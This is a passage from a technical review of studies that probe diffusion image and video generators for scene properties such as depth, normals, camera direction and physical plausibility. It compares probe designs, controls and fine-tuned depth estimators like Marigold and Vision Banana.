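Most of these tests start from a finished picture, but in *DiffusionBrowser*, Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) probed a model during generation. They fitted linear probes at different blocks and steps of a 50-step run of Wan 2.1, a video diffusion transformer with 30 blocks. Another model, DiffusionRenderer, labelled the 1,000 generated videos for depth, normals, base colour (albedo), *roughness*, which is higher for an unglazed plate than for a glazed one, and *metallicity*, which is high for a steel spoon and low for a plastic one.

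The scores below are PSNR, a logarithmic measure of squared error. Higher is better, and a 10-point increase means a tenfold smaller squared error. The last column shows the scores of existing estimators when given the clean estimate from step 5.

| Property | Linear probe, step 2 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Estimator on the clean estimate, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 14.52 | 15.52 | 15.69 | 11.64 |
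| Normals | 18.92 | 19.54 | 19.82 | 18.45 |
| Base colour | 13.88 | 15.51 | 15.97 | 14.81 |
| Roughness | 15.56 | 15.75 | 15.71 | 14.72 |
| Metallicity | 10.98 | 11.22 | 11.25 | 17.22 |

Depth and normals are close to their final scores by step 5, while the score for the colours of the video itself keeps rising, from 17.96 at step 5 to 19.60 at step 10. The last column gives scores for estimators run on the clean estimate, a comparison missing from the Stable Diffusion study, which gave its depth estimator the noisy picture. The linear probes still score better on four of the five properties. The margin for normals is small, and the one for depth may be partly due to the different scales on which estimators express depth.

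Metallicity is the exception. A small convolutional decoder raises its PSNR at step 5 from 11.22 to 16.42, but the average squared error barely changes (0.128 for the linear probe, 0.131 for the decoder). Average PSNR rises sharply when a few clips are predicted almost perfectly, so the gain may come from clips that contain no metal. The flat scores for roughness are also hard to interpret, because Hong and colleagues give no score for always guessing the average map.

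Hong and colleagues also changed activations at step 5 until the decoder's output showed different colours, sharper depth edges or flipped normals. In some videos the scene changed accordingly and kept its lighting and texture. In others the change faded. For example, a sphere added to the activations dissolved over later steps. Attempts to produce physically implausible geometry also failed. The researchers show examples but report no success rate.

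### Layers and noise levels

The studies agree fairly well on which layers to probe. In Stable Diffusion, Zhan and colleagues got their best results on all seven questions from the second of the decoder's four stages, and Chen and colleagues had also found depth easiest to read in the decoder. In Wan 2.1, the scores level off between blocks 10 and 20, and those for depth and normals drop at the last block. Different properties may share activations. *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes recovered plausible normals from a small diffusion U-Net trained only to predict albedo from a picture.

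The best noise level depends on what the experiment measures. Zhan and colleagues got their highest scores at t between 0.02 and 0.36. They added noise to finished photographs, which destroys information about the scene, so low levels naturally do best. Hong and colleagues measured how soon a scene becomes readable while it is still forming. Their scores in Wan 2.1 level off between steps 5 and 15 of 50, which would be t of about 0.9 to 0.7 if the steps were evenly spaced.

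In Zhan and colleagues' results, the probe for material did best at the lowest noise level and the one for the same-plane question at the highest. This would make sense if material shows mainly in fine texture, which noise hides first, while floors and walls cover large areas. But scores change little between neighbouring noise levels, so the exact order of the other properties means little.

### Generators compared with self-supervised encoders

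Stable Diffusion beats OpenCLIP and DINOv1 on every question in Zhan and colleagues' test, but it does not clearly beat DINOv2. It leads DINOv2 by 3.9 points on the perpendicular-plane question and 1.8 on the same-plane question. On the other five questions, the two models are within a point of each other, and DINOv2 is ahead on three. Zhan and colleagues report no error bars, so such small gaps could be due to chance.

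Du and colleagues found a similar near-tie after adding LoRA to both networks. For normals, DINOv2 had a lower average error (19.74 degrees versus 20.31), but Stable Diffusion had a lower median error (12.54 degrees versus 13.72). Stable Diffusion was therefore more accurate at the typical pixel but made more large mistakes. For depth, Stable Diffusion was ahead by about 2%.

How generators compare with self-supervised encoders depends heavily on the encoder. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) trained depth readouts on frozen activations and measured the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. On indoor photographs, the share was 95% for a large DINOv2 model but 70% for a large MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image.

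Generators vary just as much. VQGAN came last on all seven of Zhan and colleagues' questions, behind DINOv1, although both were trained on ImageNet. Learning to generate images evidently does not guarantee better scene features than self-supervision, and Stable Diffusion's good results may come as much from its larger and more varied training data as from denoising.

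## What a successful probe does and does not show

A probe that recovers depth from a network's activations can support claims of different strengths. One is that depth is decodable, meaning that some readout, however complex, can extract it. Finished pictures also meet that standard, since MiDaS estimates depth from pixels alone. A stronger claim is that depth is easy to decode, for example with a weighted sum of the activations at each position. No weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values gives its distance, so a network whose activations pass this test has done part of the computation needed to estimate depth. A probe score cannot show whether the model uses the depth information to make the picture.

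### Controls on the probe

Chen and colleagues used an untrained network as a baseline, which guards against accidental patterns but does not show where the information came from. An untrained network still passes on some information about its input, in scrambled form. A higher score on the trained network therefore shows that training made the property easier to read, but not whether the property was already readable in the network's input. Researchers have to probe the input as well to find that out.

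A control task tests the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in language research in 2019, and Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, describes it as a way to separate what a representation contains from what a probe can memorise. Researchers fit the same probe to invented labels that the activations have no reason to encode. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real property means little. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, ran a simple check of this kind on probes for motion in video models. They shuffled the labels between videos, fitted every probe again and got an average R² of −0.056. (R² is the share of the variation in a property that a readout explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.)

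Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe can compute the property itself from more basic information in the activations, while a weak one can miss information that is there. In Ghorbani's account of the debate, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the best-performing probe, and in another paper that year they reported accuracy against the probe's complexity. The right choice depends on the claim. The best available probe is suited to testing whether depth can be decoded at all, and a very simple one to testing whether it is easy to decode.

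### Information and usable information

There is a limit to what a network can add to its input. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that a computation cannot create information about a property that its inputs did not already hold. A diffusion model computes its activations from the noisy input x_t and the prompt, and then computes the clean estimate from the activations and x_t. For any property of the finished result, this gives:

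information in the clean estimate ≤ information in the activations and x_t ≤ information in x_t and the prompt

(For a U-Net, the middle term must cover several layers at once, because skip connections carry information around any single layer.) In this sense, the activations of every diffusion model contain at least as much information about the scene as the image does, so we learn nothing about a particular model from that fact alone.

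*Usable information* can grow from layer to layer. It measures how much seeing the data improves the predictions of the best readout in a chosen family, such as all weighted sums. Suppose that one number in a video's latent is either 1 or −1 in each of two frames, and that the video shows something impossible whenever the number flips. The possible videos are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the impossible ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these groups, so the latent has no usable information about plausibility for linear readouts. A layer that computes the absolute difference adds no information, but it outputs 0 for possible videos and 2 for impossible ones, so a linear probe can now separate them perfectly.

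### The claim that video models "know more than they show"

Video generators often produce motion that breaks physical laws. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether the generators' activations nevertheless distinguish possible events from impossible ones. They used existing videos from the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks. In the impossible IntPhys videos, an object may vanish or change shape. They encoded each video as a latent, ran the sampler backwards to noise in 100 steps, and recorded the activations along the way. They then used linear probes on these activations to classify each video as possible or impossible.

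Halfway along this path, probes on a version of Wan with 1.3 billion weights averaged 81.27% over the two benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained to predict missing content, reached 71.36%. Linear probes of the clean latents scored 50%. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the latent lacks the physical signal and that the diffusion model constructs it.

The data-processing inequality rules out a literal reading of this conclusion. The network computed its activations from the clean latent and the prompt, so they cannot hold more information about plausibility than those two do. Ghorbani looked for the missing signal in the latents of the 360 videos in IntPhys's development set. Averaging each latent over time and space gave chance accuracy, as Esmati and colleagues had reported. This average ignores the order of the frames, so it is poorly suited to detecting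 an event, but linear readouts that kept the order did hardly better. Ghorbani then divided each frame into a 4 × 4 grid and took the absolute change in each cell from one latent frame to the next, much as in the two-number example. A linear readout of these changes gave the possible video the higher score in 78% of matched pairs.

That figure is not comparable with the 81.27%, which is for videos judged one at a time. On single videos, the readout of absolute changes reached only 62%. So the transformer may well make plausibility much easier to read than this simple step does, as Ghorbani acknowledges. Even so, a linear probe at chance does not show that the signal is absent.

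Kneifl and colleagues make a similar claim about gravity. They simulated rolling balls, collisions and projectiles, with 200 videos of each, added noise to the videos and probed three video transformers (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0). For gravity and launch angle, probes of the activations scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher in R² than equally simple probes of the models' input, even at the lowest noise level they measured. They conclude that the models construct this information during denoising. But the clean latent already contains the information about gravity, because it decodes into a video that shows the ball's whole arc. For properties that stay constant through a clip, such as gravity, the input probes read an average over all frames, which hides acceleration just as it hides a vanishing object. They averaged the activations too, but only after attention had combined information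 across frames.

In the same study, Kneifl and colleagues also probed a single latent frame, which covers about four frames of video in two of the models and eight in CogVideoX. Near the ball, the clean latent gave an R² for gravity of only 0.07 to 0.12, while the network's activations gave 0.41 to 0.81. The network must have collected information from the rest of the clip and stored it at the ball's position.

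### Reading the clean estimate as carefully as the layers

Ghorbani's main experiment analysed the activations and the model's own clean estimate in the same way. It used two text-to-motion models, MDM and MotionDiffuse, which turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into the joint positions of a moving body. No simulator enforces physics in these models, and the bodies sometimes hover above the ground. The joint positions determine the centre of mass and the contact with the floor, so one can compute the physics of any motion, including a clean estimate, without an outside estimator such as MiDaS.

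A fifth of the way through denoising, Ghorbani trained readouts to predict properties of the finished motion from the clean estimate, from a layer's activations, or from both. Each readout could be linear or a small neural network, with its settings tuned on prompts held back from training. The quantity of interest is:

gain from the layer = score(estimate and layer) − score(estimate)

The table shows results for the 50-step version of MDM. Dynamic balance is where the body's centre of mass is heading relative to the area under its feet, and a body is in flight when no foot touches the ground. The last two rows come from prompts about jumping. The scores for balance and fall rate are R², and the other two are AUC, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

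| Property of the finished motion | Computed from the estimate | Linear probe of a layer | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of the layer | Tuned readout of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| In flight | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Floating or falling | 0.837 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| Fall rate | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

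In the first two columns, which resemble the comparisons in earlier studies, the layer scores higher than the estimate on every row. With tuned readouts, this advantage disappears for balance, flight and floating. Across MDM's two versions and MotionDiffuse, adding a layer to the estimate improved the scores for balance and flight by at most 0.01. To check that the method could detect a gain this small, Ghorbani added a weak artificial signal to the activations. For balance, the readouts detected even a signal that added 0.005 to R².

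The fall rate of jumps is the exception. Early in denoising, adding a layer raised R² by about 0.08 in both versions of MDM, so the layers contain information about how fast a body will fall that these readouts could not yet extract from the estimate. The gain shrank to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and was below 0.02 by 60%. It has to vanish by the end, when the estimate becomes the finished motion. In MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it dropped to zero in one of two repeat fits.

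The null result for balance and flight is less secure than the inequality behind it, which guarantees only that the estimate holds no information that the layers lack. The layers could still hold more than the estimate, and a stronger readout might find it. The results also depend on the amount of data. In a pilot study with 64 prompts, balance computed from the estimate beat the best linear probe of a layer (0.832 against 0.814), but the probe did better once Ghorbani had more training prompts. For floating, the layers added information in the main data sets, where few prompts produced airborne bodies, but not in the larger set of jumps.

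### What this implies for early depth in images

Ghorbani did not test depth in pictures, so applying the result to Stable Diffusion is an inference. Giving MiDaS and TRACER the clean estimate instead of the noisy picture would make Chen and colleagues' comparison fairer, but not fully fair, because neither network was trained on such blurred images. A fair test would train a readout to predict the final depth map from early clean estimates, then check whether adding a layer's activations improves the prediction. The readout would have to use information from the whole picture, because the latent has far fewer numbers at each position than a self-attention layer does.

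The test would also need several pictures per prompt. The words "hotel room" already predict a good deal about a depth map, so a probe can score well by recognising the prompt. Ghorbani removed this advantage by subtracting each prompt's average from both the predictions and the true values. The Stable Diffusion data do not allow this correction because every picture had a different prompt.

In the closest published comparison, by Hong and colleagues, a linear probe of Wan 2.1 predicted depth at step 5 of 50 better than existing estimators did from the clean estimate. Other scores from the study suggest the estimators were at a disadvantage. DiffusionRenderer, the network that supplied the depth labels, reached a PSNR of only 5.17 from the clean estimate. If depth runs from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 everywhere scores at least 6.02, so DiffusionRenderer had evidently failed on this input. The linear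 probe also beat the decoded clean estimate on the colours of the video itself, by 17.96 to 16.98. This probably reflects the probe's training rather than hidden knowledge of colour, because the probe was trained to match finished videos, whereas the autoencoder's decoder had no such training on early estimates.

Work on predicting image quality has a similar imbalance. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) attaches small trained networks to an image generator's activations after about 20% of the steps. According to Ghorbani, these networks outperform an off-the-shelf evaluator applied to the decoded clean estimate. This again compares a trained readout with an untrained one. In reviewing related work, Ghorbani names no study that trained both equally.

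If what was found for motion also holds for images, most of the probes' early lead on depth would disappear in an equal test. Given the fall-rate result, some of the geometry might still be readable in the layers first.

### Testing a probe outside its training range

A probe can also succeed by reading visible cues that happen to track the property. Ding (2026) tested for this in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, using the direction from which a camera views a scene. The study covers four image diffusion models (the transformers PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and DiT-XL/2, and the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and four encoders (DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP).

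Each scene has a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. For every camera position, the renderer adjusts the camera so that the centres of the spheres stay on the same two pixels. The viewing direction then affects only the perspective, shading, shadows and look of the floor. Ding fitted linear readouts to images from cameras on circular paths, and tested them on new scenes with cameras on elliptical paths. Parts of the ellipses lay well outside the region the training cameras covered. For comparison, a small neural network received only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. The table gives average errors in degrees; guessing gives an average error of 90.

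| Source of the readout | Within the training region | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Outline and shadow measurements | 2.4 | 63.4 |

Within the training region, the measurements alone do as well as any of the models, so an ordinary probe score could not distinguish a representation of direction from a few image cues. Outside it, the measurements fail and most of the models' readouts hold up. (The viewpoints are new only to the readout, since the models may have seen similar ones in training.)

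But the result depends on the objects. When cylinders replaced the spheres, the readouts of PixArt-α and DINOv2 failed outside the region too. With scanned household objects, the diffusion transformers' errors there exceeded 90 degrees, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MAE did best.

Kneifl and colleagues also tested the same probes in new conditions, for example by replacing the ball with a soda can or changing the camera angle. After rescaling the probes' output on ten videos, they got median R² values of 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, close to the scores in the original scenes. Open-Sora's median fell from 0.84 to 0.30, a drop that would have been hard to predict from its original score.

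### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Esmati and colleagues added noise to one transformer block at a time during generation and measured how much their probes' plausibility scores for the resulting videos fell. In Wan, the scores fell most when the noise was added to early blocks, with the largest drops around blocks 3 to 5, although the probes detected plausibility best at block 22. So the layer where a property is easiest to detect may not be the one that affects the output most. But noise added to an early block passes through all the later ones, so early blocks would probably look important for almost any property.

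To change which way a ball rolled, Kneifl and colleagues pushed the activations towards the probe's direction for "rolling right" during the noisiest phase of generation. They used only starting noise that otherwise produced a ball rolling left. In all three models, the push reversed the ball more often than a prompt asking for it. The prompt worked in 30% of cases for Wan and in 4% or fewer for the other two. Pushing towards "left" reversed none, but those balls were already rolling left, so an equally large push in a random direction would have been a better control. They did not manage to steer any other property, so they have high probe scores for speed and gravity but no evidence that the models use either property.

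Ding's intervention shows that "use" can itself mean more than one thing. As the camera's direction α changes, the difference between the two spheres' activations follows a simple rule:

change in activations ≈ w₁·cos α + w₂·sin α

The lists of weights w₁ and w₂ are the same for every scene, so the activations trace a path in one fixed plane. At block 6 of PixArt-α, this rule explains 71% of the variation in test scenes. When Ding erased the variation within the plane at that block, the error of readouts at the next block rose from 7 to 37 degrees. Erasing six other directions that carried at least as much variation raised it only to 9 degrees. Later layers therefore get much of their information about direction through this plane.

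But the plane does not control the picture's viewpoint. Ding regenerated eight rendered scenes while holding the plane at values for a camera turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The view moved by at most 7 degrees, and the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor texture changed instead. According to Ding, this happens because the edit acts only on the spheres, while the viewpoint depends on evidence spread across the floor, the shadows and the background.

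## Using image generators for other vision tasks

Further evidence comes from training image generators to do other tasks, such as outlining objects or estimating depth. If a generator learns such a task with little extra training, its earlier training probably taught it something relevant. A generator that learns many tasks this way has probably learned something general about scenes from making pictures.

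The strength of this argument depends on which weights researchers train. Some freeze the generator's weights and train only a small readout of its activations. Success then shows that the activations already held the information, with the caveats that apply to any probe. Others *fine-tune* the generator, meaning they continue training its weights on the new task. The network may learn part of the skill during this training, so its success mainly shows that the generator was a good starting point.

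### Features from a frozen generator

The usual method, much like that of Zhan and colleagues, is to add noise to a real photograph at a chosen level t, run the network once, and keep the activations of one or more middle layers. *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) used this method to label every pixel of a photograph with a class, such as mane, hoof or saddle. Its U-Nets worked directly on pixels, and each was trained on unlabelled pictures of one subject. Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues combined activations from five decoder blocks at t of about 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which gives 8,448 numbers per pixel. They then trained ten small neural networks on 20 to 40 annotated photographs to predict each pixel's class from these numbers, and combined the predictions by vote.

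The table gives the mean *intersection over union* (IoU) as a percentage. The IoU for a class is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together. The mean is taken over all classes. IoU is stricter than Dice. The chair masks that earlier had a Dice score of 0.8 have an IoU of 0.67. SwAV, like MAE, is a self-supervised encoder.

| Subject (annotated photographs) | Diffusion model | MAE | SwAV | GAN encoder |
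|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms (40) | 49.4 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 22.4 |
| Faces (20) | 59.1 | 58.8 | 56.9 | 53.9 |
| Cats (30) | 53.7 | 52.4 | 45.1 | 32.0 |
| Horses (30) | 65.0 | 63.4 | 54.0 | 26.7 |

Baranchuk and colleagues trained MAE and SwAV on the same unlabelled pictures as the diffusion models, a control that most later comparisons lack. The diffusion model clearly beat MAE only on bedrooms. On faces and cats, its lead was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the test sets held only 20 to 30 pictures each. MAE and diffusion models both learn by restoring damaged images, so these features may depend more on learning to restore images than on being able to generate them from nothing.

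*Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIFT, a method that matches points between two images without a trained readout. Given the tip of a cat's ear in one photograph, DIFT looks for the position in the other with the most similar activations. The team tested it on SPair-71k, a benchmark with 12,234 test pairs in 18 categories and large differences in viewpoint and scale. A match counts as correct if it lies within a tenth of the object's size from the annotated point. Diffusion features scored more than 14 percentage points higher than those of comparable contrastive networks, which learn to give matching inputs similar features.

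This result cannot be attributed to a readout. Tang and colleagues did use SPair-71k to choose the layer and noise level, but they ran the same search for the other self-supervised features and kept the chosen settings for two other benchmarks. DIFT shows that activations identify corresponding parts of different objects, but it does not show that they encode distance or shape.

### Choosing a layer and a noise level

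In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) examined what different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-describe a list of activations using only a few active units (here 32), in the hope that each unit stands for one recognisable thing. They then looked at which pet photographs activated each unit most. Units at the bottleneck responded to photographs with similar compositions, such as dogs seen from the side. Units in the second decoder stage responded to particular breeds, and units in the third responded to textures such as grass.

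A small classifier trained on the same activations gave matching results. At t = 0.025, it identified the breed correctly in 88.6% of test photographs using the second decoder stage, but in 70.0% using the bottleneck. Zhan and colleagues also got their best results from the second decoder stage. For the broader categories of Caltech-101, such as elephants and sailing ships, the units at the bottleneck separated the classes best, probably because overall shape is enough to tell them apart.

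Removing slight noise requires little knowledge of the objects, and heavy noise hides them, so the best noise level depends on the task. Units for pet breeds were purest at t = 0.025 and those for Caltech-101 at t = 0.2. Baranchuk and colleagues found that they could identify large regions at higher noise levels than small ones. In their photographs, as in Zhan and colleagues', the noise only concealed a global structure that was already there, although they attributed the poor features at high noise to that structure not having emerged yet.

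### Frozen diffusion transformers

Activations from transformers need extra preparation before they are compared. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports that PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, unlike Stable Diffusion 2.1, produce some activations far larger than the rest. These can dominate a comparison between two positions. For example, the lists (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although they agree only in the first entry. The paper's method, DiTF, rescales the activations with the network's own normalisation layers before comparing them, which requires no training.

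Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram found little sign of localised objects in a transformer. When they mapped the three main components of its activations to colours, the colours blended across the picture, whereas Stable Diffusion's second decoder stage showed clear regions. But *Stitch* found object locations in single attention heads, which a summary of whole layers can miss. Researchers have studied transformers less overall, and *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still describes their internal representations as "significantly less understood".

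In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with the 4-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of the transformer FLUX.2 Klein. They took activations from one block of each generator at t = 0.7. The first test used an algorithm to locate an object from the features alone. The second matched parts of different objects on SPair-71k, and the third matched the same physical point in different views of a room. All scores are percentages.

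| Frozen features | Locating an object | Matching parts of different objects | Matching points between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | 54.8 | 56.1 | 40.7 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion | 39.3 | 57.8 | 27.6 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 9 billion | 52.5 | 59.3 | 25.6 |

The generators did slightly better than DINOv3 at matching parts but much worse at matching points between views, the test that depends most on 3D structure. Other blocks might have done better. The noise level was also far higher than in the Stable Diffusion studies, since at t = 0.7 on a straight-line schedule the noise is more than twice as strong as the image. A setting that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

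### Marigold and the measure δ1

Ke, Obukhov and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion into a depth estimator called Marigold in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023). *Marigold* (2025), a later account of the method, describes the procedure. The original autoencoder encodes both a picture and its depth map as latents. Training adds noise to the depth latent, and the U-Net learns to remove it, with the picture's clean latent as an additional input. Only the U-Net's weights change. For a new photograph, the sampler turns noise into a depth latent, which the autoencoder decodes into a depth map.

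Marigold's training images came from two rendered collections, HyperSim (interiors) and Virtual KITTI (streets), because a renderer can output the depth of every pixel. Marigold still worked on real photographs. Ke and colleagues attribute this to what the image generator had already learned about scenes.

The usual score for depth is δ1, the share of pixels for which

max(d / d*, d* / d) < 1.25

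where d is the predicted distance and d* the true one. If a wall is 4 metres away, any prediction between 3.2 and 5 metres counts as correct. δ1 therefore rewards a roughly correct layout and is insensitive to fine relief. Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues (2026), in *Marigold V2*, list scores of 96.4% for Marigold on the indoor photographs of NYUv2 and 91.6% on the street scenes of KITTI, after training on 74,000 images. MiDaS, trained on 2 million, scored 88.5% and 63.0%. Both models predict relative depth, so the evaluation first fits a scale and an offset to the true distances.

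### Vision Banana

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim of this kind in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They fine-tuned Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to answer vision questions by drawing pictures. The resulting model, Vision Banana, can mark a requested object in yellow or paint a room in colours that encode distance. Earlier work had shown that generators could draw rough versions of such maps on request, but not in a format precise enough to score.

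For depth, Gabeur and colleagues first compress the distance d, in metres, to a number between 0 and 1. With their constants, the formula simplifies to:

f(d) = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

This number then sets a colour on a path along the edges of the RGB colour cube, from black to white. The first 2 metres cover about 31% of the path, and everything beyond 10 metres takes up the last 25%. Since the formula is reversible, a program can turn the colours back into metres.

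On average, Vision Banana scores better than Depth Anything 3, a dedicated depth estimator, and Lotus-2, a specialist in surface normals, but its advantage is less consistent on individual data sets. Surface normal errors are in degrees, and a dash means the average excludes that data set.

| Data set | δ1, Vision Banana | δ1, Depth Anything 3 | Normal error, Vision Banana | Normal error, Lotus-2 |
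|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 | 0.948 | 0.963 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| DIODE, indoor | 0.917 | 0.838 | 13.8 | 18.6 |
| ETH3D | 0.935 | 0.917 | – | – |
| KITTI | 0.915 | 0.953 | – | – |
| ScanNet | – | – | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | – | – | 29.1 | 28.9 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.918 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

Vision Banana's leads on depth and surface normals both depend on the DIODE data set. Without it, Depth Anything 3 would be ahead on depth (0.944 to 0.933), and Lotus-2 has the lower error on all three other data sets for normals. Lotus-2 is itself a fine-tuned image generator, so the comparison on normals could not show that generators beat other networks. However, Vision Banana estimates depth without the information about the camera's lens that Depth Anything 3 receives. Unlike Lotus-2, it had also never trained on Virtual KITTI 2.

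Fine-tuning did little harm to image generation. Human judges preferred Vision Banana's images to Nano Banana Pro's in 53.5% of text-to-image comparisons and 47.8% of editing comparisons.

### What fine-tuning adds

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the representations it needed and that fine-tuning only unlocked them. This is hard to check because the main text doesn't give the number of images used. They mixed the vision data into the generator's original training data at a "very low ratio", but a small share of a very large training run can still be many images. The labels for the 2D tasks came from existing models, so some of those models' knowledge may have passed to Vision Banana. The 3D tasks used rendered scenes.

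Google has also kept the base model's architecture and training data private, and the model may have been trained on depth maps or outlines before fine-tuning began. Vision Banana is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from denoising in particular.

Jadon and colleagues built Open Vision Banana to repeat the experiment with public models and data. They fine-tuned FLUX.2 Klein on 2.1 million training pairs for the versions that never trained on the test data sets, and on 3.8 million for the others. Both totals include ordinary generation and editing examples. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the larger model reached a mean IoU of 73.9, ahead of Vision Banana's 69.9, by taking a majority vote over 20 attempts per photograph with different colour codes. A single attempt averaged 65.6. On NYUv2, the surface-normal error was 19.9 degrees, compared with 17.8 for Vision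 Banana.

A result from Jadon and colleagues supports the idea of unlocking. They separated errors in the regions from errors in the colours by giving each painted region the class that covered most of it in the true map. After 12,500 training steps, this correction raised the larger model's IoU from 51.1 to 83.6. By step 93,000, the uncorrected score had climbed to 68.1, while the corrected score had risen only to 85.9. So the model drew good regions long before it reliably used the right colours. However, by step 12,500 it had already seen 2.4 million training examples, counting repeats, and the correction can inflate the score of a model that splits one object into several pieces.

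Other results suggest that fine-tuning improved the frozen features as well as teaching an output format. In the smaller model, the score for matching points between views rose from 27.6 to 40.7, level with DINOv3, and in the larger one from 25.6 to 30.5. Some of the geometric information that researchers find in a fine-tuned generator may therefore come from the fine-tuning.

The starting models also differ widely. On ReasonSeg, a benchmark of indirect requests such as "the place where piano players should sit", the smaller FLUX.2 Klein scored 18.5 before fine-tuning and 41.2 after. Jadon and colleagues cite a score of 70.2 for Nano Banana Pro without any fine-tuning. "Unlocking" may therefore be a fair description for Nano Banana Pro but not for FLUX.2 Klein. The open models mostly kept their editing ability, but their scores for following text prompts fell slightly.

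### Comparisons with non-generative networks

If generative training makes these networks good at depth, a non-generative network fine-tuned on similar data should do worse. The closest comparison to this test uses δ1 scores that Pavlovic and colleagues compiled. They include scores for Depth Anything V2, which starts from the non-generative network DINOv2, and Marigold V2, which starts from the image-editing transformer Qwen-Image-Edit.

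| Estimator | Training images | NYUv2 | KITTI | ETH3D | DIODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 74,000 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 96.0 | 90.7 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 54,000 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 93.7 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 62.6 million | 97.9 | 94.6 | 86.5 | 95.2 |
| Marigold V2 | 74,000 | 98.0 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 97.1 |

Depth Anything V2 was trained on slightly fewer images than the original Marigold but did better on three of the four data sets. A network can evidently learn depth from a modest number of pictures without first being trained to generate images. In *BRIDGE* (2025), large DINOv2 encoders fine-tuned on synthetic data also transferred well to real photographs, although an image generator had made the training pictures.

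Marigold V2 is better evidence for generators, since it beats even the version of Depth Anything V2 trained on 62.6 million images. During training, Pavlovic and colleagues pushed its activations towards DINOv3's features of the true depth maps, but a version trained without this did almost equally well after 160,000 steps of the first training stage. The choice of generator mattered more. With a similar recipe, the average relative depth error was 7.5% starting from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4.9% from FLUX.2 Klein and 4.1% from Qwen-Image-Edit.

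The networks in these comparisons also differ in size and original training data, so the comparisons cannot establish that learning to generate images caused the differences in results. An image editor's original training data may also have included depth maps. Marigold V2 no longer removes noise and instead converts a photograph's latent into a depth latent in a single pass. Its accuracy is therefore evidence about the generator's weights as a starting point, not about the denoising process.

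Du and colleagues found with their small adapters that random weights are a much worse starting point, so pretraining of some kind clearly helps. But generators also benefit from features learned in other ways. Xu and colleagues describe aligning a generator with DINOv2 as compensation for the "inherent semantic deficiencies of generative models". They also report, from work on a method called HASTE, that alignment helps for roughly the first 200,000 training iterations, but after 400,000 it can erase detail that the generator is being trained to capture and that DINOv2 does not supply.

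No published study appears to have fine-tuned a generator and a non-generative network, similar in size and pretraining data, on the same vision tasks. Outside groups could not make this comparison with Vision Banana because its data is private, but they could now make it using the data pipeline and training code that Jadon and colleagues have released.

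## Changing attention maps and features to change the layout

Many image editing methods overwrite or steer a generator's activations while a picture is forming, without changing its weights as fine-tuning does. If copying one set of activations from a source picture also copies its layout, those activations can control layout. Researchers developed most of these methods to improve image editing, so their experiments often lack the controls needed to study how the network works. But the experiments cover far more kinds of activation than the probe-guided interventions of Chen and colleagues.

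### How a self-attention map groups patches

Suppose a picture has only four patches: a cat's head, the cat's body and two pieces of wall. A self-attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each patch, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The weight that patch i gives to patch j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

weight(i, j) = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m)

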